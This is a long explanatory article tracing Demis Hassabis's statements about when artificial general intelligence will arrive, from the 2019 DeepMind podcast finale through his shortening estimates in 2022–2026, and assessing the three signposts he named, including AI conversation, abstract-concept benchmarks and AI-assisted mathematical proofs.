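# Demis Hassabis on AGI in the 2019 finale of DeepMind: The Podcast, and how his forecast has changed since

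## The 2019 interview and how far away it placed AGI

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher and the chief executive of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In September 2019 DeepMind ended the first season of its podcast with a 37-minute interview with him. Much of it was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a machine that can do whatever a human mind can do. In the published transcript, DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*, he doesn't say what year AGI will arrive or how many years away it is. He lists some abilities he would expect to see on the way to AGI, and says of them, "we're nowhere near yet".

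In the published version, the interviewer, mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry, asks Hassabis what AGI is, how he will know when he is done and when he became convinced that it was possible, but never when it will come. DeepMind commissioned the series, so nobody in the room had the job of pressing him for a forecast. *Welcome to the DeepMind podcast* (Fildes and Christie, 2019) describes twelve months of joint work with Fry on an eight-part series for listeners without a technical background, with mostly DeepMind staff as guests. The finale came out on 17 September, and DeepMind's official page, *The Podcast* (2019), calls it a "special extended episode".

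Hassabis was 43. At 13 he had ranked second in the world at chess for his age, and as a teenager he worked on the hit computer game Theme Park. He then took a computer science degree at Cambridge and later a doctorate at University College London on memory and imagination in the brain. He told Fry that he had chosen these steps with a company like DeepMind in mind. He founded DeepMind in November 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, to "solve intelligence" and then use the result to solve everything else. Google paid $600m for it in January 2014, according to Hodson's early 2019 magazine profile, *DeepMind and Google*. By the end of 2018 DeepMind had 700 employees, 400 of them with doctorates, according to *Probably the smartest brain in Britain* (Whipple, 2018), in the Times Magazine.

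DeepMind became famous for its game-playing programs. In 2016, its program AlphaGo beat a champion of the board game Go in Seoul, about a decade before experts had expected a program to do so. The later AlphaZero started with only the rules, played against itself repeatedly, and adjusted its play based on the results. With the same design, it then learned chess, going from random moves to superhuman play within a day. It learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward when they succeed, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned the reward.

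That was general in the sense that one method worked for several games, but it was still far from a general mind. Hodson pointed out that DeepMind's program for the Atari game Breakout would fail if someone moved the on-screen paddle even slightly higher, and that the method needs a clear score, which rarely exists outside games. Current and former researchers at DeepMind and Google told Hodson anonymously that they doubted such methods would lead to AGI. Hassabis was more hopeful about the method, but he too told Fry that the systems of the day were "still quite nascent" and "not yet properly general purpose".

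Hassabis warned that there is no agreed definition of AGI. He said that he and Legg think of it as a system capable of a wide range of tasks. He set a higher bar for human-level AGI, which should manage "the full spectrum of cognitive tasks that humans can" at least as well as humans do. He called this "one reasonable definition", and it is the one that matters for his forecasts. In a 2026 interview, transcribed by the site Versolexis, he again defined AGI by all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind and said that DeepMind had always been consistent about it. The choice of definition affects any forecast date, since a program that does many things passably could arrive years before one that does everything a person can.

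Fry then asked about the threshold. Hassabis called that a philosophical issue and offered some signposts: a scientific discovery by an AI at the level of a Nobel prize, natural conversation (which chatbots have since made ordinary), and the learning of abstract concepts. He described these as "nowhere near yet". The phrase gives no timescale, and although it rules out an expectation of AGI in two years, it fits an expectation of fifteen years about as well as one of sixty.

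### The time phrases in the transcript

Years and decades come up often in the interview, always in connection with something else.

| Hassabis's words | What he was talking about |
|---|---|
| "over the next decade or two" | Research on AGI safety: how to specify a system's goals and give it human values |
| "over the next decade" | Scientists, regulators and the wider public agreeing on rules, as biologists have done for their own field |
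| "in the next few years" | A better understanding of how AI systems work, perhaps with mathematical proofs about how to limit them |
| "in the next few years" | Climate change, inequality and similar problems getting worse |
| "in the near future" | The coming of "something like AI" |
| "a few hundred more years" | What civilisation might achieve with AGI already around |
| "10 years, maybe even 20 years" | How long DeepMind's first investors had to be willing to wait |

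In his remark on safety research, Hassabis gives "the next decade or two" as the period in which he expected to see the work that "needs to be done there". This remark is the easiest to misuse because the answer opens with "technical questions around AGI" and closes with that time span, so a reader skimming for a date could take it as a forecast that AGI would arrive between 2029 and 2039. It supports only a weak inference that he probably did not expect AGI very soon, since he foresaw ten or twenty years of safety research. It gives no latest date for AGI, which could just as well arrive halfway through the research.

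Hassabis mentioned investors who would wait 10 to 20 years when explaining why he had avoided ordinary venture capitalists, who in Europe wanted ten times their money back within three to five years. He had gone instead to Silicon Valley billionaires who would hold out for a thousandfold return. Counted from DeepMind's founding, that wait would end between 2020 and 2030, which could similarly be misread as a forecast for AGI. Investors could also make a return without AGI. By Hodson's account, the early investors made 5,000% when Google bought the company, less than four years after its founding.

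The phrase "in the near future" is harder to dismiss, because Hassabis seems to have meant AGI. He said he would be pessimistic about the world's problems "if there wasn't something like AI on the way", and described that AI as "the most amazing transformative technology that humanity's ever invented", which fits AGI better than a Go program. But he was probably speaking loosely, since he had said a few minutes earlier that the main signposts of AGI were nowhere near. He had also used versions of the line in two interviews published the year before, with Whipple and with the writer Martin Ford, without giving a timeframe.

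### What he said elsewhere before 2020

His plainest remark on timing from this period is almost four years older than the podcast. *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015) quotes him as saying, in a public lecture at the British Museum on 4 November 2015, that human-level general AI "is many decades away", and reports that he wanted the debate about its ethics to start anyway. Clemency Burton-Hill's profile of him in the Observer, from February 2016, also describes AGI as "many decades off", but that wording is hers. "Many" can hardly mean fewer than three, so the lecture implies an arrival date of about 2045 at the earliest. The remark may overstate how far away he thought AGI was, because he used "many decades" again that evening when someone in the audience brought up Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI, and a speaker who is calming an audience has a reason to stress the distance.

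Suleyman, his co-founder, gave a shorter timeline the following year. At a London conference in December 2016, he said general AI was at least a couple of decades away, according to Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016), which mistakenly calls him the CEO, Hassabis's position. His figure was a minimum, so it did not contradict Hassabis's forecast.

The two interviews from 2018 are longer, but neither gives a date for AGI. Whipple's profile appeared on 15 December, and Fry knew it, because her introduction borrows its joke about Hassabis's social graces. In the profile, Hassabis expects AI to learn to devise hypotheses and design experiments, and then to "make a major breakthrough at the Nobel prize level of challenge". Whipple places this "in the medium term", but outside the quotation marks, so the phrase may not be Hassabis's own. Such a breakthrough would be a sign of progress towards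 AGI, not AGI itself. Nine months later, Hassabis said the same kind of discovery was nowhere near. Whether he had become more cautious depends on how long "the medium term" was meant to be.

Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, came closest to getting a specific year from Hassabis. Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI, including Hassabis, between February and August 2018, and asked each for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing. Five declined. The other 18 gave years from 2029 to 2200, with an average of 2099, which was 81 years away. The median, which Ford does not give, is 2093, so the average is not late just because of a few extreme answers. Only four people chose a year before 2068. Ford called the survey very informal and the result pessimistic, since most other surveys had clustered between 2040 and 2050.

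Only two of the 18, the futurist Ray Kurzweil (2029) and the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2200), let Ford print their names beside their guesses. Hassabis therefore either declined or gave one of the 16 anonymous answers, which range from 2036 to 2188. Nothing in the book supports attributing 2036 or 2038 to him, even though he led a company devoted to AGI and gave short estimates in later years. Ford suggested to The Verge (2018) that people with shorter time frames were probably afraid of being held to them, but he was guessing about the group and didn't identify anyone.

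On the record, Hassabis gave Ford a list of milestones instead of a year. He said that AI still had to learn abstract concepts and apply them to unfamiliar tasks, understand language better, and use the new methods to handle symbols as older AI programs could. "We're a long way from all of those," he said. What he told Fry a year later was similar and about as vague. He again spoke of a decade only when discussing other things. He expected most AI systems to stop being black boxes within ten years, and he hoped that AI would speed up scientific discovery over the same period. Ford let every interviewee revise the text before publication, so the lack of a year for AGI is unlikely to be an oversight.

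A later recollection by Hassabis is hard to reconcile with these statements, but it is poor evidence for what he thought in 2019. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he said in the 2026 interview that Legg had predicted in 2010 that AGI would take 20 years, and added "I think we're pretty much on track". That would put AGI in about 2030, some eleven years after the podcast. If Hassabis believed this in 2015, it is odd that he called AGI "many decades away" when he expected it in fifteen years. The forecast may have been Legg's alone at the time, or Hassabis may have preferred to sound cautious in public. He did not mention it to Fry in the published interview, and he told the story only after the prediction had begun to look good.

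### What may be missing

Hassabis is also a guest in episode 7, *Towards the future*, about the attempt to build a general-purpose learning system, which DeepMind released a week before the finale. Its official page has no transcript. The audio could include a remark about when AGI might arrive, but that would be separate from the interview with Fry.

The finale may be shorter than the original conversation. The series had an editor, David Prest, and Fry later mentioned a passage that is missing from the 2019 text. According to the unofficial transcript on Versolexis, when Hassabis returned to the podcast in December 2025, she told him that she had gone back to "the transcript of our first interview" and found him favouring a theory that consciousness was a consequence of evolution. Earlier in that conversation, she had recalled their very first interview as the one about "root node" problems,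 his term for scientific problems whose solution opens the way to many others. That description matches the 2019 episode, so she may have been reading from a longer version that DeepMind never released.

She may also have mixed up two interviews. She interviewed Hassabis again for the last episode of the second season, *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (2022), and its blurb mentions his views on consciousness. By then he was also willing to estimate how many years away AGI was.

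## How his estimate shortened from 2022 to 2026

In the second-season finale, which DeepMind released on 15 March 2022, Fry asked Hassabis when he would bet on AGI arriving. He said he "wouldn't be super surprised" if it came "in the next decade or two", according to the excerpts in *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI*. By October 2026 his estimate was two to three years. The first answer implies a date between 2032 and 2042, and the second implies 2028 or 2029. His estimate shortened mostly because he revised his forecast, rather than because time had passed. It did not shorten steadily. In January 2025 he had already given nearly the same date as in October 2026, but two months later he went back to a later one.

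The estimates in between come from interviews, talks and later episodes of the podcast. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, reported what Hassabis told a Wall Street Journal conference. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, interviewed him at DeepMind's offices, and the journalist Steven Levy interviewed him on camera for WIRED's *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI* (2025). The March 2025 estimate comes from a press briefing. In Newsio's *AI that can match humans at any task will be here*, he expects the missing abilities to "start coming to the fore" over five to ten years, which isn't quite a prediction of finished AGI by then. The only source for about January 2026 is the episode description for The Tech Download's *How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely*, which gives the range in the podcast's words,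 not his.

Two of the 2026 estimates also need some care. He spoke at Stanford in May, and McDowell (2026) published the conversation in June with an automatic transcript that puts AGI "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year" away. The "20, 30" makes sense only as the year 2030. The October figure comes from the Wall Street Journal's magazine, as reported by other outlets. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, gives the number outside quotation marks, so it may be a paraphrase.

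| Date | What he said | Time remaining | Implied arrival | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | "in the next decade or two" | 10–20 years | 2032–2042 | DeepMind podcast |
| May 2023 | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | Up to 10 years | By 2033 | Bove |
| August 2024 | He would not be surprised by AGI in the next decade | Up to 10 years | By 2034 | DeepMind podcast |
| January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | 3–5 years | 2028–2030 | Kantrowitz |
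| March 2025 | "over the next five to 10 years" | 5–10 years | 2030–2035 | Newsio |
| June 2025 | "maybe 50% chance" in "the next five to 10 years" | 5–10 years | 2030–2035 | WIRED |
| December 2025 | "our timelines are 5 to 10 years" | 5–10 years | 2030–2035 | Versolexis |
| About January 2026 | "5–10 year window" (the podcast's words) | 5–10 years | 2031–2036 | The Tech Download |
| April 2026 | "a very good chance of it being within the next 5 years" | Under 5 years | By 2031 | Versolexis |
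| May 2026 | "only a few years away", about 2030 | About 3–5 years | 2029–2031 | McDowell |
| October 2026 | "It's soon", "I'm updating nearer and nearer" | 2–3 years | 2028–2029 | Kanchwala |

The rows for March 2022, August 2024 and December 2025 are the closest to a fair comparison, because Fry interviewed Hassabis on the same podcast each time.

### How much of the change is revision

The midpoint of Hassabis's range for the time left until AGI fell by 12.5 years, from 15 years in March 2022 to 2.5 years in October 2026. About 4.6 years of that drop is the time that passed between the two estimates. The other 7.9 years came from him revising his forecast, which moved the midpoint of his arrival dates from early 2037 to spring 2029.

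About half of that revision came in the last ten months. In December 2025 the midpoint of his range was still mid-2033. He had been saying "five to ten years" since March, so the midpoint had moved nine months later.

His forecast date did not move earlier if we measure from January 2025 instead. The range he gave Kantrowitz that month had its midpoint in January 2029, slightly earlier than the midpoint from October 2026. His estimate fell from four years to two and a half between the two interviews, which is no more than the 21 months that had passed.

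It is unclear why the midpoint of his estimate moved later by more than three and a half years between January and March 2025. He gave no reason, and may not have thought he was changing his estimate. The interviewers' questions probably had some influence. Kantrowitz had just suggested "a couple years", and Hassabis corrected him upwards to three to five. When Levy suggested five years in June, Hassabis agreed and then widened it to five to ten. Since his answers can differ by three or four years within two months, the figure of eight years is not reliable, though the direction of the trend since 2022 is fairly safe.

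Midpoints are a crude measure. People say they "wouldn't be super surprised" by things they consider less likely than not. If Hassabis meant that AGI had a one in three chance of arriving by 2042, his date for even odds was later, and he has shortened his estimate by much more than eight years. Only two of his later statements include something like a probability. The "maybe 50% chance" of June 2025 could mean even odds by 2035, or that the odds become even at some point between 2030 and 2035. The "very good chance" of April 2026 must mean better than even odds by spring 2031. Depending on the reading, his date for even odds moved by anywhere from a few months to more than four years between the two statements.

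### The 20-year plan

Hassabis has described his view as much steadier than this. In the April 2026 interview, the podcaster Harry Stebbings asked whether his estimate had changed over time. "Not really," Hassabis said, in the transcript on Versolexis, and brought up Legg's 20-year forecast from 2010. He said that he and Legg used to extrapolate from the growth in computing power and the progress in algorithms. He had also told Fry in August 2024 that the 20-year project was on track, and in June 2025 he told Levy it was "pretty much dead on track". Six months after the Stebbings interview, he said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", but the table shows that his estimates were already getting shorter before April 2026.

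Little from before 2020 supports his version, and his 2015 estimate of "many decades away" contradicts it. He told Stebbings that Legg's old blog posts with the predictions are still online. Those posts would be good evidence of what Legg believed at the time, but weaker evidence of what Hassabis believed.

Legg's forecast seems to have been stable. In the February 2022 episode of the podcast, a month before Hassabis's "decade or two", Legg said he had "always felt that somewhere around 2030-ish it was about a 50-50 chance". He added that if AGI did not come within a decade, it might take "three decades or so". Fry said Legg had been making such predictions for more than 20 years. Legg has also given 2028 as the date for even odds, so his estimates have ranged from about 2028 to 2030. Hassabis sounded less sure than Legg that season. If Hassabis had been relying on the plan in March 2022,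 the obvious answer to Fry would have been eight years.

Twenty years from DeepMind's founding is November 2030. Only his Stanford estimate is centred on that year. The open-ended estimates from 2023, 2024 and April 2026 include it, and so do the ranges from March and June 2025, near their early end. The December 2025 range begins a few weeks after it. The March 2022 range begins too late, unless "in the next decade or two" also covers the first ten years, and the October 2026 range ends a year too early. The phrase "on track" has therefore accompanied estimates with midpoints from 2030 to 2033, and it's hard to think of a recent estimate of his that would have counted as off track. The twenty-year plan probably did exist, at least as Legg's extrapolation, but Hassabis's public estimates came to agree with it only after 2022.

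### His reasons, and what was still missing

At first his reasons were general. In 2022 he called progress "pretty phenomenal", and in 2023 he told the conference that he saw no reason for it to slow down and that it might accelerate. He was more specific after Google's developer conference in May 2026. According to Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*, he said that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, were starting to work, that "coding is starting to work properly", and that AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. That same week he told the Stanford audience that several advances he had expected to come later had arrived together, and that no single one had convinced him.

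He also told them that his biggest surprise in 15 years of research was how well transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, learned language from internet text alone, without acting in the world. Chatbots then became a product, and companies invested heavily in the field. Hassabis would have preferred to build AGI in something like CERN, the shared European physics laboratory, and he thinks it would have arrived "maybe 10 years later" that way. If he is right, the commercial race alone could explain a revision of eight years. The timing also fits, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after he had given Fry his estimate of a "decade or two".

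The cut in October 2026 is harder to explain. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) called it an open question which technical progress had led to the change. A Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), names Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that Hassabis also runs, as one basis for the new forecast. The company's newest system is more than twice as accurate as its predecessor on the hardest cases of how molecules bind to proteins. But the report doesn't quote Hassabis making that connection, and better drug design is progress in one specialised field, which is weak evidence of progress towards a machine with every ability of the human mind.

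His list of missing abilities changed much less than his predicted dates. In January 2025 he named reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a distant goal into smaller ones. He also said that AI systems were inconsistent and could not invent their own scientific hypotheses. In December 2025 he described thinking systems, which spend extra time working on an answer, as perhaps "50% of the way there". In April 2026, speaking with Stebbings, he still listed memory, long-range planning and consistency, but no longer reasoning.

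The shortcoming Hassabis mentions most often is inconsistency. He calls today's systems "jagged intelligences" because they can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but fail an easy problem phrased in an unusual way. In December 2025 he told Fry that they still couldn't play a decent game of chess, eight years after AlphaZero. He expects a general intelligence not to have such gaps.

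Continual learning became prominent in the same interview. Today's models stop learning when their training ends, and laboratories have not worked out how to add new knowledge to a system that took months to train. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes Hassabis as saying the problem "has not been cracked yet". He suspects the answer may resemble what the brain does in sleep, when it replays the day's memories and merges some of them into what it already knows. The summary of the interview on the site Stellar Moments puts AGI one or two breakthroughs away.

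He is less certain about world models, which learn how physical things move and affect one another. In December 2025, DeepMind was testing its world models with simple experiments, such as balls rolling down tracks, and found that the models followed Newton's laws only approximately, which was not accurate enough for robots. In April 2026 he gave even odds that AGI would need something beyond large language models, perhaps world models, but he expected it to build on language models rather than replace them. A month later he told Semafor that AGI would have to understand the physical world.

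The timing of one or two breakthroughs is hard to predict. A forecast of two to three years assumes either that they are close or that more computing power will make them unnecessary. AI could also speed up the search for them. On a panel at Davos in early 2026, Hassabis treated it as an open question whether AI could improve itself without a human in the loop, according to Stellar Moments' *The Cautious Optimist* (2026).

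Evidence from DeepMind is mixed on whether its research had sped up. In October 2026, the month of Hassabis's shortest estimate, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Then, in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, since AI might help a good deal without yet speeding up overall progress. Steady progress can also justify a shorter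 forecast if less work remains than expected. But the October report doesn't support the idea that Hassabis cut his estimate because DeepMind's research had sped up.

### Did he lower the bar, or talk up his product?

Judging by his wording, Hassabis did not shorten his estimate by lowering his bar for AGI. In January 2025 he required "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", and in October 2026 much the same, which matches his 2019 bar for human-level AGI. If anything, he has become stricter, because he has dropped the looser sense of AGI that he also mentioned in 2019 and added the Einstein test, which requires scientific discovery at the highest level. But nobody has a list of all human cognitive capabilities, so a future announcement that a system has them would depend heavily on who was judging.

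The other suspicion is about motive, because the head of an AI laboratory gains from short forecasts, which attract investors, staff and attention. Hassabis has made this point about his competitors. At Stanford he said there might be "ulterior motives behind some of that messaging, raising money, other things", and that some competitors were "way too certain".

His record up to early 2026 is a reasonable defence. In March 2025, he said AGI was five to ten years away. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, had recently forecast AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two or three years, and Jeetu Patel of the network company Cisco expected meaningful evidence of AGI that year. Hassabis also has less need to impress investors than the founder of a start-up, because Google pays for his research out of its profits. His later forecast of two to three years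 came 21 months after Amodei's, so it still implies a later date.

He has another reason to stress how close AGI is, since he wants governments to act. He said at Stanford that society needed to hear it "because we don't have long to prepare". When he proposed a standards body for AI in July 2026, he spoke of a "precious window before AGI arrives", according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. His forecasts are therefore part of his argument for government action, though this doesn't show that he exaggerates, because someone who believed in a short timeline would say the same.

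### Other forecasters

Hassabis's forecast is now somewhere in the middle of a very wide range. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), its forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower milestone than Hassabis's AGI and could come first. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as demanding as his AGI, so the group is more optimistic than he is on that point.

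The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates than Hassabis's in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens within the century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of prediction. The panel answered in April and May, before the AI advances of the autumn, and its milestone differs from his. But an AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind ought to be able to do most of those jobs, so the gap of about 20 years mostly reflects a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

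## The three signposts he named and what has happened to them

The three signposts that Hassabis gave Fry in 2019 can be checked now, unlike a forecast for 2029. AI now converses naturally. It also learns many abstract concepts, though not dependably. Whether it has made a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize depends on how strictly one reads him. It arguably has made one in mathematics, but it has not produced an accepted new theory in natural science, which Hassabis now asks for.

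### Natural conversation

In DeepMind's transcript, Hassabis said he was waiting for AI that "can use language and converse with us in a naturalistic way", but he named no test for this.

Large language models gained the ability to converse in two stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and to do that well it has to pick up grammar, facts and the way one remark answers another. Its developers then train it on example conversations and on people's ratings of its replies, so that it answers questions and keeps to the subject. GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI released seven months before the podcast, wrote plausible paragraphs but was no use as a conversation partner. ChatGPT followed a little over three years after Hassabis said that AI was nowhere near this ability.

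The best-known controlled evidence comes from a version of the Turing test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran with 284 participants for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

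GPT-4.5 did this well only when instructed to play a particular kind of person. Without that persona, its score fell to 36%. This matters for a test of imitation, but much less for Hassabis's signpost, because he asked for natural conversation, not deception. A chatbot that gives itself away by being too polite can still be easy to talk to. Five minutes is a short time, but AI has clearly passed this signpost.

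### Learning abstract concepts

Hassabis didn't give Fry an example of an abstract concept. A year earlier he had told Ford that AI needed to learn such concepts and apply them to unfamiliar tasks, so a reasonable test is whether a system can work out a new rule from a few examples and use it on a different task.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a test of this in November 2019, two months after the podcast. Each puzzle in his ARC-AGI series shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers doesn't help much.

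Ordinary language models did badly on these puzzles, with GPT-4o scoring 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, reached 87.5% using a very large amount of compute. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version in March 2025, and eleven months later Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on it.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People could finish all the games, while the best models of the time scored below 1%. Much stronger models have come out since, so that score is little evidence of what the systems of December 2026 can do. It does fit a complaint Hassabis made at about the same time. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview by a Google colleague, he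 said that large language models could not even "learn a new game".

The inconsistency he often complains about is relevant to this signpost too. He told Manyika that a slight change in how a question was posed could still cause the models to make mistakes in elementary mathematics, and that this would not happen to a human mathematician.

People who understand a concept can usually still apply it when the wording changes, so such failures suggest that the models sometimes get the right answer without fully understanding the idea behind it.

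By contrast, the mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that AI can handle very abstract concepts, since proving a deep theorem requires it. On balance, AI has mostly reached this signpost. It can learn an abstract rule and use it, but not as consistently as Hassabis wants, and it doesn't keep what it has learned after the conversation ends.

### A discovery at the level of a Nobel prize

Hassabis told Fry that it would be "a big watershed moment" when an AI "comes up with a new scientific discovery that's of Nobel prize-winning level". He added that such a system would be "capable of some kind of true creativity in some sense", which is a very loose requirement. By this wording, the AI has to make a new and important discovery itself, but it doesn't have to choose the question or produce a theory.

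The obvious candidate is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists had worked on this problem for fifty years. AlphaFold 2, which Hassabis and John Jumper presented in 2020, learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had determined in the laboratory. It then predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known. Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry "for protein structure prediction" (introduction to *FIRESIDE CHAT*, Indian Institute of Science, 2026).

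A Nobel prize has gone to work done with AI, but it doesn't meet the signpost, because the committee honoured a method of prediction that people came up with. AlphaFold produced the structures, none of which would have won a prize by itself. Hassabis seems to agree. Just after the call from Stockholm, he spoke to the Nobel Prize's website about the "best scientists paired with these kinds of tools".

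#### The proofs of 2026

The mathematical results of late 2026 are much stronger candidates. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had worked on it for about six weeks with the company's model, Claude. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the release consisted of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, instead of a conventional paper.

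Lean can't check whether the formal statement at the top of a proof is the one mathematicians care about. For the Riemann hypothesis, Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others confirmed that it was, and the organisations behind Lean certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Other mathematicians have since shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines.

Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Lean has checked both proofs. Claude wrote Anthropic's paper, and according to VentureBeat, only AIs judged whether its formal statements match the informal ones.

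AI's share of the credit differs between the two cases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof", so a human shares the credit for the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude seems to have had a larger part in Anthropic's proof of Valiant's conjecture, which had been open for 47 years, since it also wrote the paper. It's hard to deny that this proof took creativity "in some sense".

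By the 2019 wording, AI has probably reached this signpost too, although there is no Nobel prize for mathematics and a strict reader could say that a theorem isn't a scientific discovery. Hassabis was describing a level, and few results in any field are harder or more famous than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2018 he had spoken to Whipple of a breakthrough "at the Nobel prize level of challenge", which suggests that he had difficulty in mind. He has also used mathematical examples ever since when explaining what he wants from AI.

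It has not done so by his later standard, because people posed both questions. Before the proofs existed, Hassabis told Manyika that solving a hard problem was impressive but that posing a beautiful or meaningful one, such as the Riemann hypothesis, would be much more difficult. Within the year, an AI had helped to answer Riemann's question, but no AI is known to have posed one as good.

#### A new theory in natural science

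A new theory would satisfy the 2019 wording without any argument about what counts as science. The closest candidate is a contested attempt to combine gravity with quantum theory, which physicists have failed to do for about a century. In November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, posted an 83-page paper written with the help of the company's GPT-6 Astra. According to VentureBeat, the paper proposes a quantum version of Einstein's theory of gravity for space without matter, and reproduces some results that physicists already trust, such as the formula for a black hole's entropy.

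Such a theory must agree with known results, but agreement is weak evidence that it is true, since rival approaches can match some of those results too. Lean is of limited use here because it can check the mathematics but not whether nature behaves that way. Chandrasekaran was also a full partner in the work, and the problem was an old one.

In another result from the same month, the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for defining the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, on a grid of points in space and time. GPT-6 Astra then did most of the detailed proof, which is a common division of labour. Craig called the outcome "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". The result gives an existing theory a firmer basis but doesn't offer a new one.

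### The Einstein test

Hassabis has restated the third signpost several times, and it has become more demanding. In March 2022, in the *DeepMind* excerpts, he said he would watch for "a truly original idea", a new theory in science "that ends up holding", or an AI that finds its own problem to solve. In January 2025 he asked Kantrowitz whether a system could invent Go, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

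Hassabis proposed the version that became known as the Einstein test during his visit to the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) on 17 February 2026. He suggested training an AI on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The IISc transcript dates the theory to 1950, a slip for 1915. Kanchwala gives the February version correctly, but 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives a cut-off of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers as the target. That is wrong for February, though it resembles something Hassabis said in July 2025 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*).

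| Date | What the AI would have to do | Knowledge cut-off | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Make a discovery of Nobel prize level | None | DeepMind |
| March 2022 | Have an original idea, find a new theory that holds, or choose its own problem | None | *DeepMind* |
| January 2025 | Invent Go, or find relativity | What Einstein knew | Kantrowitz |
| July 2025 | Find special and general relativity, or invent a game as deep as Go | 1900 | Lex Fridman Podcast |
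| Early 2026 | Find general relativity | 1910 | Hassabis and Manyika |
| February 2026 | Find general relativity | 1911 | IISc |

The February version, with its 1911 cut-off, is a good deal easier than the one from the previous July, which used 1900, although Hassabis gave no sign that he meant to make it easier. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and by 1911 he had also published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which was his starting point for general relativity. An AI with a library from 1900 would have neither.

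The test would be hard to run properly because far less text existed by 1911 than today's models learn from, and a single modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer. Researchers have begun exploring the general idea, though. Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens* reports on work testing whether language models trained only on historical knowledge can retrace groundbreaking discoveries. Hassabis said in February that existing systems could not pass his test and that AI was "still a few years away" from it.

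One of Hassabis's own researchers doubts that language models alone will ever invent a theory like general relativity. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses that theory to distinguish three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds patterns in data, deduction derives consequences from premises, and abduction invents explanations. Einstein had too little data for induction, and he couldn't deduce his premises because they were where his deductions began. Zahavy accepts that a language model given those premises could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, but he thinks it has no mechanism for inventing them. He proposes models that simulate the physical world as a remedy.

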